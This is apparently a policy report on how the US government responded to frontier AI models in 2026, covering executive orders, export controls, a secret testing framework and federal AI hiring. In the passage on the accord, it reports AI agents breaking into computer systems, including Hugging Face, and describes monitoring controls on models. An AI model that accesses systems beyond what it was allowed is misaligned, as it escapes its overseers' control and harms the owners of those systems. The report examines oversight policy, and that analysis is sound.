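The testing center's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI stayed in effect after the order ended, though Axios reports that the Trump administration renegotiated them to fit its own priorities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements did not cover every frontier developer or give the public access to the results.

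### From Mythos to the Super Intelligence Force

The government reacted faster after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Days after April 7 | Legal force on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 5 | Testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | 28 | Voluntary |
| June 2 | Executive Order 14409 | 56 | Voluntary |
| June 12 | Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 66 | Binding on Anthropic until June 30 |
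| August 1 | Deadline for the framework on advanced models, which the White House says it met | 116 | Voluntary |
| September 29 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 175 | Voluntary |
| October 4 | Super Intelligence Force | 180 | None |

Trump's order took 56 days, about a sixth as long as Biden's. It was narrower, and its drafters had a testing center to draw on and an earlier order to learn from. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in the two orders are similar. Trump's order could have come even sooner. In May he abandoned a draft that would have given the government 90 days of access to each model, and the version he signed allows 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

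Mythos probably explains the first few responses better than the last two. The September accord followed a series of incidents in which AI models had accessed computer systems they were not supposed to. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, so the lag measured from that incident is roughly two months, not six.

More than four notable models came out between April 7 and October 4, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Moonshot's Kimi K3, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are counted here as one. Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 all appeared during the 60 days that the June order gave officials to write the framework, so the government had to deal with the first two before it had decided how to handle such models. But counting releases can exaggerate the lag, since a new model needs a new policy only if it can do something dangerous that earlier ones could not.

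### How Executive Order 14409 works

Section 3 of the order concerns models that are unusually good at hacking. It requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA to develop a classified benchmark (a standard set of secret tests) and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Defense Department representatives. The order doesn't mention CAISI, but the Commerce Department has a consulting role through the director of NIST.

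Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations was public, and a company could check its own records to see whether it applied. But the amount of computing is a poor guide to how well a model can hack. Trump's threshold measures the ability that worries officials, though it is harder to apply. Someone has to test a model that already exists, and developers can't find the qualifying score in the published order.

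A participating developer would first ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If so, the developer would give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The order says these partners should help secure critical infrastructure, and the developer and the government would select them together. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before general release, so the public could wait considerably longer than 30 days.

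It also sets no criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish some, because a company that runs a power grid currently can't tell whether it qualifies. The choice of partners matters commercially as well as for security, because a bank that gets a model early can repair its software before a competitor knows what to look for.

The order states that nothing in this section authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks secured this language because he feared that the largest laboratories would capture a licensing system. Breaking Defense (2026) observed that companies still could not opt out of the National Security Agency's oversight, since the order tells the agency to run the benchmark whether or not they take part.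 That is true of models anyone can buy or download, but the agency would need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, and the order gives it no power to demand a copy.

### The binding exception

On June 2, the administration signed an order that ruled out licensing. Ten days later, it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license for two models. The letter carried financial and civil penalties. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which could take a few weeks. The order had set a July 2 deadline for that work, but the controls ended on June 30.

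The department could move this quickly because it reinterpreted existing laws. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other lets it require a license when an export might reach a foreign military intelligence service. The department had not previously used either law to restrict every foreign person worldwide.

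The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought it had none. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

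So the fastest response in 2026 was also the most coercive and among the least secure legally.

### The secret framework

On August 3 a White House official said the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline" but would not say what it contained, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went over it with companies at staff-level meetings. Three people familiar with the discussions said the administration planned to show the details only to participants, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order did not require the framework to be published.

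In early September, more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked for the release of the White House framework for testing AI models (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). It was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). By then Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against abuses of executive power, had sued for the document under the Freedom of Information Act. The group also wanted the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the scheme (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

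The lawsuit has produced little. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported in mid-September that the government had handed over 132 pages, which revealed almost nothing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials later refused to provide the key documents, despite an agreement reached in September. In a letter of October 30, officials claimed that all 30 records covered by a narrowed request were exempt from disclosure. As of November 6 the framework was still secret, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) found no court ruling on the exemptions in the documents it examined.

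The government did have to list the records it was withholding. The list includes the framework, a seven-page Word document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated July 31. It also includes 28 messages in which the government told AI companies which trusted partners it had cleared to use a covered model before release. The messages date from June 25 to September 17. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group and Anthropic restored Mythos to selected organizations. The government was therefore approving partners five weeks before it had a finished framework.

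There is good reason to keep the benchmark secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model to score just below the threshold. That reason doesn't obviously apply to the rest of the framework. The order called for rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and the government's use of models. Publishing those rules would not help anyone hack, and small developers can't plan for rules they can't read. The Cato Institute (2026), which usually objects to regulation, criticized the framework because outsiders could not learn who was covered, by what criteria or why.

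### The accord and the task force

On September 29 Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its text fits on one page. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into systems.
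2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of the others and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

This is a sensible structure, and banks have long used something similar. But the accord creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". Each company finds its own outside auditor, so the concerns about auditors' independence apply too. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks presented the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

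Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to build on the accord. It coordinates federal agencies and deals with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organizations, according to Open Magazine. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the force has no statutory authority. It gives its four leaders no powers beyond those of the offices they already hold, and a later president could dissolve it as easily as Trump rescinded Biden's order.

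### What the states did

California and New York have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, but Congress has not. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. California generally gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and New York gives them 72 hours. California fines companies up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California also protects employees who report dangers, and New York's law creates an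 office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Neither state requires a company to get approval before releasing a model.

The states were slower than the White House, with California's law coming almost three years after ChatGPT's release. But a governor cannot cancel the law by executive order, and it makes companies' safety plans public, which the federal framework does not.

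### Whether Congress lacks expertise

Four years after ChatGPT's release, Congress had passed no comprehensive law on frontier models. One common explanation is that Congress had closed its own source of technical advice. The Office of Technology Assessment, created in 1972, studied subjects such as missile defense and genetic engineering for Congress, under a board split evenly between the parties. After Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections, they cut off the office's funding, and it closed in 1995. The law that created it is still in force, so Congress could revive the office by funding it again.

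Other offices have taken over part of the work. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office set up a team for science and technology assessment. It also does some hands-on work, including a test of chatbots in November 2026. Outside groups also pay for scientists and engineers to work in congressional offices. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run such fellowships since 1973, and the nonprofit TechCongress since 2016. A fellow can help write a bill, but most leave after about a year, often before the bill gets a vote.

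Congress's existing advisers seem to have understood the June order well. Only 37 days after Trump signed it, the Congressional Research Service had identified the order's main gaps for lawmakers. Developers could decline to participate, officials could define the covered models too narrowly, and the review could be too short to reveal the risks. In its memo, the service explained that Congress could keep the voluntary approach or require testing by law.

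They may have lacked the means to judge some technical points, such as whether 30 days is long enough. More specialists would help, but they would also need access to a classified benchmark and a secret framework. Four House members took only six days to send the Commerce Department twelve questions about the export controls, but had difficulty getting answers from the executive branch.

Congress can also pass AI legislation when its members agree. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The House had passed it by 409 votes to 2. The law shows that Congress could act on AI with the staff it had. But it is only modest evidence against the view that Congress is slow because it lacks expertise, since members don't need to understand machine learning to see the harm in a fake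 nude photograph.

Frontier models are harder to legislate on, partly because of a dispute over whether the states or the federal government should regulate them. In summer 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, so the dispute was not simply between the parties. Opponents of the provision had argued that it would endanger children online, according to K-12 Dive. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so he still needed Congress or the courts to override them.

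This dispute makes it hard to pass even a modest federal law. Many in the industry want national rules mainly because one set would replace fifty. Supporters of the California and New York laws have little reason to give them up for a weaker federal standard. Both sides could learn from a technology assessment what a model can do, but not how much power Washington should have over the states.

The fate of the Office of Technology Assessment also suggests that good advice doesn't remove political conflict. In the 1980s its studies cast doubt on President Reagan's plan for a defense against nuclear missiles, and some Republicans came to see the office as biased. A revived office might give members a shared set of facts about AI, but its reports would probably turn some politicians against it too.

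This evidence suggests that disagreement among lawmakers, more than a lack of expertise, explains why Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. Lawmakers have already drafted detailed bills, which they could hardly have done without technical help. The shortage of expertise is more likely to affect how well Congress writes such a law and whether it notices when an agency implements it badly.

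### What a count of days leaves out

A short lag doesn't mean that a policy works. The export controls came three days after Fable's release, but they unintentionally cut off American customers too, because Anthropic said it could not quickly tell them apart from foreign customers. Biden's order took more than a hundred times as long, and Trump rescinded it before anyone could see how its reporting rule worked over several generations of models.

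Delay can also improve or weaken a policy, and the dates alone don't show which. For example, the government's review time shrank between the May draft and the June order. If competent testers need only a few weeks, the delay improved the order by sparing companies two months of pointless waiting, but if they need longer, it made the order worse.

Deadlines are also a poor guide to how quickly the government responds, because officials can meet them before a policy has any effect. They met the August deadline by finishing a seven-page document, which will protect people only if developers take part and the government can test their models in time. The June order told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days, where the government and companies would share software flaws that AI had found and coordinate repairs. The order provided no new money for any of this work, and the Congressional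 Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

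## How many AI specialists the government has hired, and why it is hard

Meeting such deadlines takes staff as well as money, and nobody knows exactly how many AI specialists the federal government employs. Officials have published several counts of new recruits since 2023, but each covers a different set of jobs, and none separates people who can test a frontier model from people who build software for a benefits office.

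### What counts as an AI job

The civil service sorts its jobs into occupational series, such as computer scientist or statistician, and no series covers AI. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) declined to create one, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue* (2024), so AI specialists are spread across many series. When OPM made them easier to hire in December 2023, it applied the change to six series, including IT specialist, data scientist, and management and program analyst. Many people with those titles do no work on AI, so searching personnel records by job title can't produce a reliable count of AI specialists.

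Congress had told OPM to estimate and forecast the number of AI employees at each agency. OPM told Nextgov/FCW that it had done so, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had seen no documentation. In December 2023 GAO also reported that the Defense Department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts required AI skills. Four months later, the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) reported that the department planned to hire more than 9,000 people for AI work by fiscal year 2025. It would be hard to check whether the department met that target.

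Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted job advertisements. Agencies had posted more than 56,000 listings for technical jobs since 2016, and a little over 1,600 of them (just under 3 percent) explicitly mentioned AI. The share rose from zero in 2016 to about 8 percent in 2024, when agencies posted 318 such listings. From the start of 2025 until the report came out in April 2026, they advertised only 160 full-time jobs that required AI expertise.

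Job advertisements are an imperfect measure of hiring, since a single advertisement can fill dozens of posts. Brookings adds that some recent postings for jobs meant to speed up AI adoption don't mention AI. But these problems affected earlier years too, so the decline after 2024 is probably real.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) estimates that federal agencies will need to hire between 730 and 1,100 AI workers in 2028 if the federal AI workforce grows by 17.6 percent over five years, and between 2,300 and 3,400 if it doubles. These figures are based on assumed growth rates, so they don't show how many specialists the agencies' work requires.

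### The talent surge of 2023 and 2024

Biden's executive order of October 2023 started a National AI Talent Surge, a campaign to bring AI professionals into federal agencies. Its organizers counted "AI and AI-enabling roles", which included data scientists, software engineers, economists, civil rights lawyers and the recruiters who hired for these roles. According to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force, agencies reported hiring more than 150 people by the end of March 2024, and three fellowship programs had added 22.

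Agencies had hired more than 200 AI experts by July 2024, against a goal of 500 by the end of September 2025, according to Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far*. In November 2024, two months before Biden left office, OPM (2024) reported that agencies had hired more than 250 "AI practitioners" in the past year. These totals apparently left out the Defense Department, whose much larger plans the task force listed separately.

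The organizers used a broad category because agencies need several kinds of expertise to use AI. An agency that wants to use it in deciding benefit claims, for example, needs a lawyer who understands discrimination as well as someone who can build the model. So the 250 were not all engineers, and few of them seem to have worked on frontier models. Bennett reports in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* that they used AI to shorten waits at Social Security, simplify tax filing and help veterans track their medical care. Some wrote policy on how agencies should use AI safely.

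The surge attracted many more applicants than agencies hired. Two of the fellowship programs received more than 2,500 applications for AI roles in the two weeks after Biden signed the order. The U.S. Digital Service, a White House team of senior technologists, drew 3,109 applicants, of whom 507 had AI or related expertise, and hired 23 people. Agencies also completed the early steps on schedule. GAO found that agencies had carried out all 13 of the requirements it examined on AI management and talent that were due by March 2024. But agencies told the task force they needed over 350 more professionals than they planned to hire.

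Most of the recruits did not stay long. Angelica Quirarte, who helped hire about 250 of them, told Bennett in April 2025 that she estimated about 10 percent, or roughly 25 people, were still in the government. She had resigned 23 days into the Trump administration, so this was an outsider's estimate, but several other former officials agreed that the administration had quickly pushed out most of the recruits.

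The estimate may be somewhat low. The U.S. Digital Corps, a two-year fellowship for early-career technologists, planned to take on 52 people for AI and related work in the summer of 2024. Its largest class yet graduated in July 2026 (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). The program has taken in no new class since Trump returned to office, so these fellows must have started under Biden, and some of them were probably part of the surge.

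### The losses of 2025

New federal employees serve a probationary period, usually one year but up to three at some agencies, during which managers can dismiss them more easily. When the new administration moved to shrink the workforce quickly, it started with probationary employees. Many AI specialists were recent hires still on probation. At least a quarter of the AI job listings Brookings found dated from 2024 or later.

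In February 2025 the administration was reportedly about to fire as many as 500 of the roughly 3,400 employees at NIST, the parent agency of CAISI, which was then called the AI Safety Institute. Most of the institute's staff were still on probation, and critics expected the cuts to destroy it, according to Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure two weeks earlier, and NIST's director had also left.

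The institute survived, but NIST as a whole lost more people than the reported plan called for. More than 700 left in 2025, and the agency shrank by 17 percent, according to *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026). Only about 80 of them took the administration's offer of several months' pay to resign, and personnel data show no formal layoffs. The rest left in other ways, such as retirement, ordinary resignation or dismissal during probation. The total doesn't show how many had worked on AI.

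The General Services Administration closed 18F in March 2025, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). The team's technologists had helped other agencies build digital services, including the tax agency's free filing program, Direct File. Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency took over the U.S. Digital Service and dismissed some of its staff. Although testing frontier models wasn't either team's main work, an engineer from a technology company could most easily try working for the government by joining one of them. The closure and dismissals will have discouraged other engineers from trying.

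In all, the government pushed out almost 20,000 technology workers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that across all occupations, 386,826 people left the government between January 2025 and January 2026 and about 122,000 joined.

In March 2026, GAO reported that the Internal Revenue Service lacked skilled workers to develop AI tools and had no strategy for finding them. The agency had lost 63 people from its research and statistics unit alone, according to CDO Magazine (2026). GAO also examined the Pentagon office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI. As of February 2026, the office had filled three of its ten positions, although all ten were authorized, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

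A shortage of specialists also affects what the government buys. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies Key Challenges in Federal AI Procurement in New Report* lists talent gaps among the barriers agencies face in buying AI. Contractors worked on 72 percent of the fully deployed agency AI systems for which Brookings could identify who did the work. An agency with no specialists of its own has to take the contractor's word that such a system works.

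### Tech Force

The administration spent much of 2025 reducing the number of technologists in government. On December 15, it announced the U.S. Tech Force, a plan to hire 1,000 technologists for terms of up to two years. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist, said they might be in place as soon as the end of March 2026.

On May 27, 2026, Tech Force's director, Kevin Hennecken, said that about 200 people had been hired and about 10 had started work. He expected more than 100 to be at work in June and 300 to 500 by the end of the summer (FedScoop, 2026). In June, about 60 were at work. On November 17, Scott Kupor put the number at "just about 500 engineers", half the original goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). He said the program was going really well.

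Tech Force still recruited faster than the talent surge, with 500 people in eleven months. The two totals aren't directly comparable, though, because the surge's included lawyers and economists who worked on AI, while Tech Force's includes engineers who may not work on AI at all. Tech Force also recruited one person for every 40 technology workers the government had lost.

The delays did not come from a lack of applicants. Kupor (2026) told agencies on June 2, in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, that they could immediately hire from a pool of 1,829 qualified technology candidates, including applicants to Tech Force and graduates of a cybersecurity scholarship program.

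Hiring was difficult partly because OPM tested and screened applicants centrally, then circulated lists from which other agencies could hire. Kupor told Nextgov/FCW that agencies weren't used to hiring this way. Their personnel offices were also confused about the rules. Agencies normally have to give priority to federal employees who have lost their jobs, and it took time to establish that this requirement did not apply to Tech Force. If it had applied, some of the technologists dismissed in 2025 would have had priority.

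Agencies also have to pay the fellows out of their own budgets, according to *US Tech Force*, an analysis from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI). LawAI compares Tech Force with the Presidential Management Fellows program, for which OPM also picked finalists and left the hiring to agencies. In the ten years before the government ended that program in 2025, on average, half the finalists never got a federal job. FAS's *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End* supports this kind of shared hiring in principle but calls its record uneven.

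Recruits still had to wait to start after an agency made them an offer, and the Energy Department's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, complained in June that this wait was too long. The Internal Revenue Service has had the same problem. At the end of 2025 it had brought in only 50 of the roughly 2,200 people it expected to hire for the tax season, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Staff cuts may have contributed, because personnel offices lost people too. A GAO report on OPM's workforce cites OPM's inspector general, who found that the agency's staff reductions had left immediate gaps in what it could do.

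Another reported obstacle was veterans' preference, the legal advantage that qualified veterans have over other applicants for most federal jobs. In summer 2026 Pete Waterman, who directs the government's program for approving cloud services, wrote on LinkedIn that the preference had made it difficult to hire through Tech Force, and was temporarily placed on leave as a result. In *GSA official says veterans' preference in federal hiring is hampering tech recruiting*, Newhouse (2026) quotes a workforce expert who said that many such rules had become "procedural hurdles" because nobody had updated them in decades. It is unclear how many candidates the preference has displaced, and agencies still have to weigh any delay against Congress's aim of helping veterans.

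Tech Force also has branches for particular departments. NASA Force began in March 2026 and the Pentagon's War Force at the end of June. War Force is supposed to recruit hundreds of engineers with skills in AI, machine learning, automation and data systems (Jamison, 2026, *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*). It is part of Tech Force (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*), so adding its recruits to the 500 could count some people twice. In November Kupor said he planned more branches of this kind (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*).

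### Software engineers and model evaluators

Tech Force is mainly for people at the start of their careers. Only 7 percent of federal employees across all occupations are under 30, and Kupor wants to change that. In August 2026 OPM set a goal that at least a third of the people agencies hire from outside government should be early in their careers (Newhouse 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*).

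The first fellow to join OPM itself had graduated from college the year before. Kupor planned to have other fellows look for signs of fraud in the health insurance program for federal employees. Tech Force lists building applications, modernizing data systems and putting AI tools into use among its typical projects. LawAI concludes that the program focuses more on replacing old computer systems than on the kind of testing CAISI does, although it thinks testing would fit the program's aims and attract stronger applicants.

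Some of these skills carry over. A model evaluator must write software, and an able young engineer could build the tools that run a test thousands of times. But someone also has to design the tests and interpret the results, and people usually learn this through research on models or work in a field such as virology or hacking. New graduates seldom have that experience, and a two-year term leaves little time to gain it.

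Experienced managers might have helped. OPM planned to borrow engineering managers from about 40 partner companies, including Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, but in late May only three or four were in the process of joining. They would also be managers of software teams, and managing a software team is different from leading research on what a model might do.

The 500 Tech Force engineers are good evidence that the government can recruit technologists again after 2025, but weak evidence about whether it can assess frontier models. Hiring ten more people at CAISI might improve that ability more than adding another few hundred to Tech Force.

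### Pay, clearances and company shares

Most white-collar federal employees are paid on the General Schedule, which paid at most $195,200 in Washington in 2025, according to IFP. Including bonuses and special rates, the America First Policy Institute puts the figure at about $250,000, roughly half its median for software engineers in industry. Researchers at frontier developers probably earn more than the median software engineer, so the pay gap is likely wider for the people CAISI most needs.

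Officials of both parties have acknowledged that the government struggles to compete with industry on pay. Biden's task force wrote that the government "cannot match private sector compensation" for technical roles. Lawfare reports that Lynne Parker, who worked on AI policy in the first Trump administration, has lamented that much higher wages draw experts to private laboratories. Stanford University's 2024 AI Index found that about 71 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry in 2022 and 20 percent stayed in universities, which left at most 9 percent for government and everything else.

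At the junior end, the pay gap depends partly on how an agency grades the job. The Digital Corps hires fellows in Washington at grade 9, for $86,000, while Tech Force hires people with similar experience at grade 14, for between $150,000 and $200,000. Using the higher grade required no new pay law, but it puts recruits one promotion from the top of the scale, and a model evaluator with fifteen years' experience may earn hardly more than a recent graduate. One person familiar with the program told Nextgov/FCW that the newcomers lacked the usual experience for their grade, and that it was unclear how this would affect their colleagues' morale.

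Model evaluators also often need a security clearance to work on classified tests. The average new employee waits two to six months for one, or longer if investigators have to look into something like foreign business ties, according to LawAI. The law doesn't require the process to take that long, and political appointees have received clearances within days. Someone who applied when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 could easily have still been waiting when the company released the finished model in June.

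Company shares are harder to deal with than a slow investigation. Federal conflict-of-interest law makes it a crime for employees to take part in a government decision that would affect their own finances. They can usually comply by selling the shares or staying out of the decision. An engineer who owns Nvidia stock and works on tax software may have few decisions to avoid, but an evaluator who kept shares in OpenAI would have to avoid working on its models and perhaps its competitors' too, which would rule out most of the job.

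Selling shares isn't always possible, because AI companies pay their staff partly in shares that become theirs over several years. Employees who leave early normally give up the shares they haven't yet received, which may be worth more than several years of federal salary. Tech Force therefore lets people from partner companies take unpaid leave and keep these promised shares. The Justice Department approved the arrangement for managers in March 2026, though some ethics experts were uneasy. It may be acceptable for someone who modernizes payroll systems, but it would work poorly at CAISI, where an evaluator could gain financially from a favorable report.

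Federal jobs used to make up for lower pay with security, but that security has been less convincing since 2025. A court eventually ruled the mass dismissals of probationary employees illegal but didn't order agencies to take many of them back. Some people were dismissed and reinstated more than once. Deirdre Mulligan, who directed the White House's national AI office under Biden, predicted to Bennett that many people would now think twice about working for the government. The applicants on Kupor's list suggest that early-career engineers still applied, but someone who would have to give up a senior research job has more to lose.

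### Exceptions to the ordinary rules

An ordinary federal hire takes about 100 days. A special hiring authority is a legal exception that lets an agency hire faster or pay more than ordinary civil-service rules allow. The government already has several it can use for AI specialists, as well as ways to borrow people from elsewhere.

| Route | What it permits | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-hire authority | Hiring a qualified applicant without rating and ranking the others or applying veterans' preference | Ordinary pay scale; only for kinds of job that OPM has approved |
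| Schedule A appointment | Hiring outside the usual competition, with qualifications adapted to the job | Veterans' preference generally still applies; often temporary |
| Senior technical post (ST or SL) | Pay above the top ordinary grade, up to about $225,700 in 2025 | OPM controls how many each agency may have |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment | Borrowing someone from a university, state government or qualifying nonprofit, who remains its employee | Usually two years, four at most; companies can't take part |
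| Interim security clearance | Starting work before the final decision | Agencies use it unevenly |

Agencies often used the faster hiring routes during the talent surge. In the surge's first months, about 30 percent of their advertisements for AI jobs used direct-hire authority, and the Department of Homeland Security used it to recruit a corps of 50 AI technologists. Brookings found that a third of AI listings since 2016 offered some kind of expedited hiring, compared with 17 percent of other technical listings.

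Tech Force hires under Schedule A, which exempted it from the rule giving priority to laid-off employees but apparently not from veterans' preference, which helps explain Waterman's complaint. Direct-hire authority would have avoided veterans' preference. Neither route shortens security investigations or gives agencies money for salaries.

Few of these exceptions raise pay much. IFP says NIST could pay senior researchers and team leaders more than the top ordinary grade through the senior technical posts or some appointments outside the competitive service. Even a salary of $225,700 is less than half the industry median given by the America First Policy Institute, and a team also needs evaluators who aren't senior enough for such a post.

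Assignments from universities can get around the pay scale, because a professor keeps the university's salary and the agency can repay all or part of it. They also let people try government work without giving up a permanent job. OPM found that some agencies were using them for AI staff. But the companies that employ most people with recent experience building frontier models can't lend staff this way. IFP considers such assignments a stopgap, not enough to staff even a small version of CAISI.

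### Whether pay is decisive

People often cite CAISI's early recruits as evidence that the government can attract first-rate AI researchers on federal pay. In 2024 it appointed Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. He had started the project that became METR and had led work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Most chatbots came to rely on this method, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. According to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, his job was to design and run tests of frontier models for dangers to national security.

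Four others joined the leadership at the same time. Adam Russell ran an AI division at the University of Southern California and had managed research programs for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Rob Reich, a political scientist, was on leave from Stanford University. Mara Quintero Campbell came from another part of the Commerce Department, and Mark Latonero had worked on AI policy at the White House.

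The group is impressive, but none of the five came directly from a frontier developer. Christiano had left OpenAI and founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, two were academics, and two were already government officials. Their appointments show that the government can compete with universities, nonprofits and other agencies for people who care about the work. They are little evidence of whether it can hire someone who would have to give up a large package of shares.

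Retention matters as well as recruitment. In July 2026, more than two years after Christiano's appointment and after a change of president, Transformer still described him as CAISI's head of AI safety. It is unclear whether the other four are still there. His staying is encouraging, but a testing center needs dozens of researchers, and a few exceptional people who accept a large pay cut don't prove that many others would.

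In junior hiring, the evidence suggests that low pay was not the main obstacle. Thousands of people applied to the talent surge at ordinary federal salaries, and in June 2026 agencies had far more qualified technology candidates than they had managed to hire. Hiring faster and giving agencies money to pay these candidates would have helped more than raising salaries again, which would mostly have added to the number waiting.

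Pay probably matters most to mid-career researchers at frontier developers, but its effect on them is hard to separate from that of losing their shares and risking dismissal. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was willing to become CAISI's director on government pay. The administration removed him within days, and a higher salary would not have kept him in the job longer.

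## What it takes to test an advanced model

The work involved in testing a frontier model determines how many evaluators the government needs and how experienced they must be. CAISI has published enough about its methods to show most of the process. Before its staff can run a test, they need a suitable version of the model, a specific danger to measure and a set of tasks that represents that danger. Afterwards they have to interpret the scores.

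Methods for testing advanced models are still unsettled. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI asked for comments on draft guidance by the end of March 2026 and acknowledged that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

### Getting hold of the model

By May 2026 CAISI had testing agreements with five American developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on May 5, 2026. Meta was not in either round, although it signed the White House accord that September.

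The May agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and do research with the companies. Developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. They can also refuse, and even a company that has signed can apparently withhold a particular model or provide only the version with its safeguards on.

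A commercial model usually has two layers of safeguards. Developers train the model to refuse some requests, and they run separate programs that screen its inputs and outputs. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), evaluators measured the abilities of Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the screening programs off but the trained refusals in place. A spy who stole one of these models could remove the refusals too, so even tests with this privileged access may understate what the model could do for an adversary.

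CAISI can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, but it needs engineers and rented chips. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai never saw the test questions. A badly configured model can look weaker than it is, so the engineers first checked their setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. Kimi K3 was harder to test because CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested it before Moonshot had published the weights. The way the model was hosted at the time limited them to a few hacking tests.

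### Choosing a danger and building the tasks

Evaluators have to decide who might misuse a model, what those people already know and which step the model might help them with, because nobody can test whether a model is dangerous in general. This requires a wide range of staff. CAISI was looking for software engineers, AI researchers, structural biologists and specialists in cybersecurity and measurement, according to Smith (2026), in *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*.

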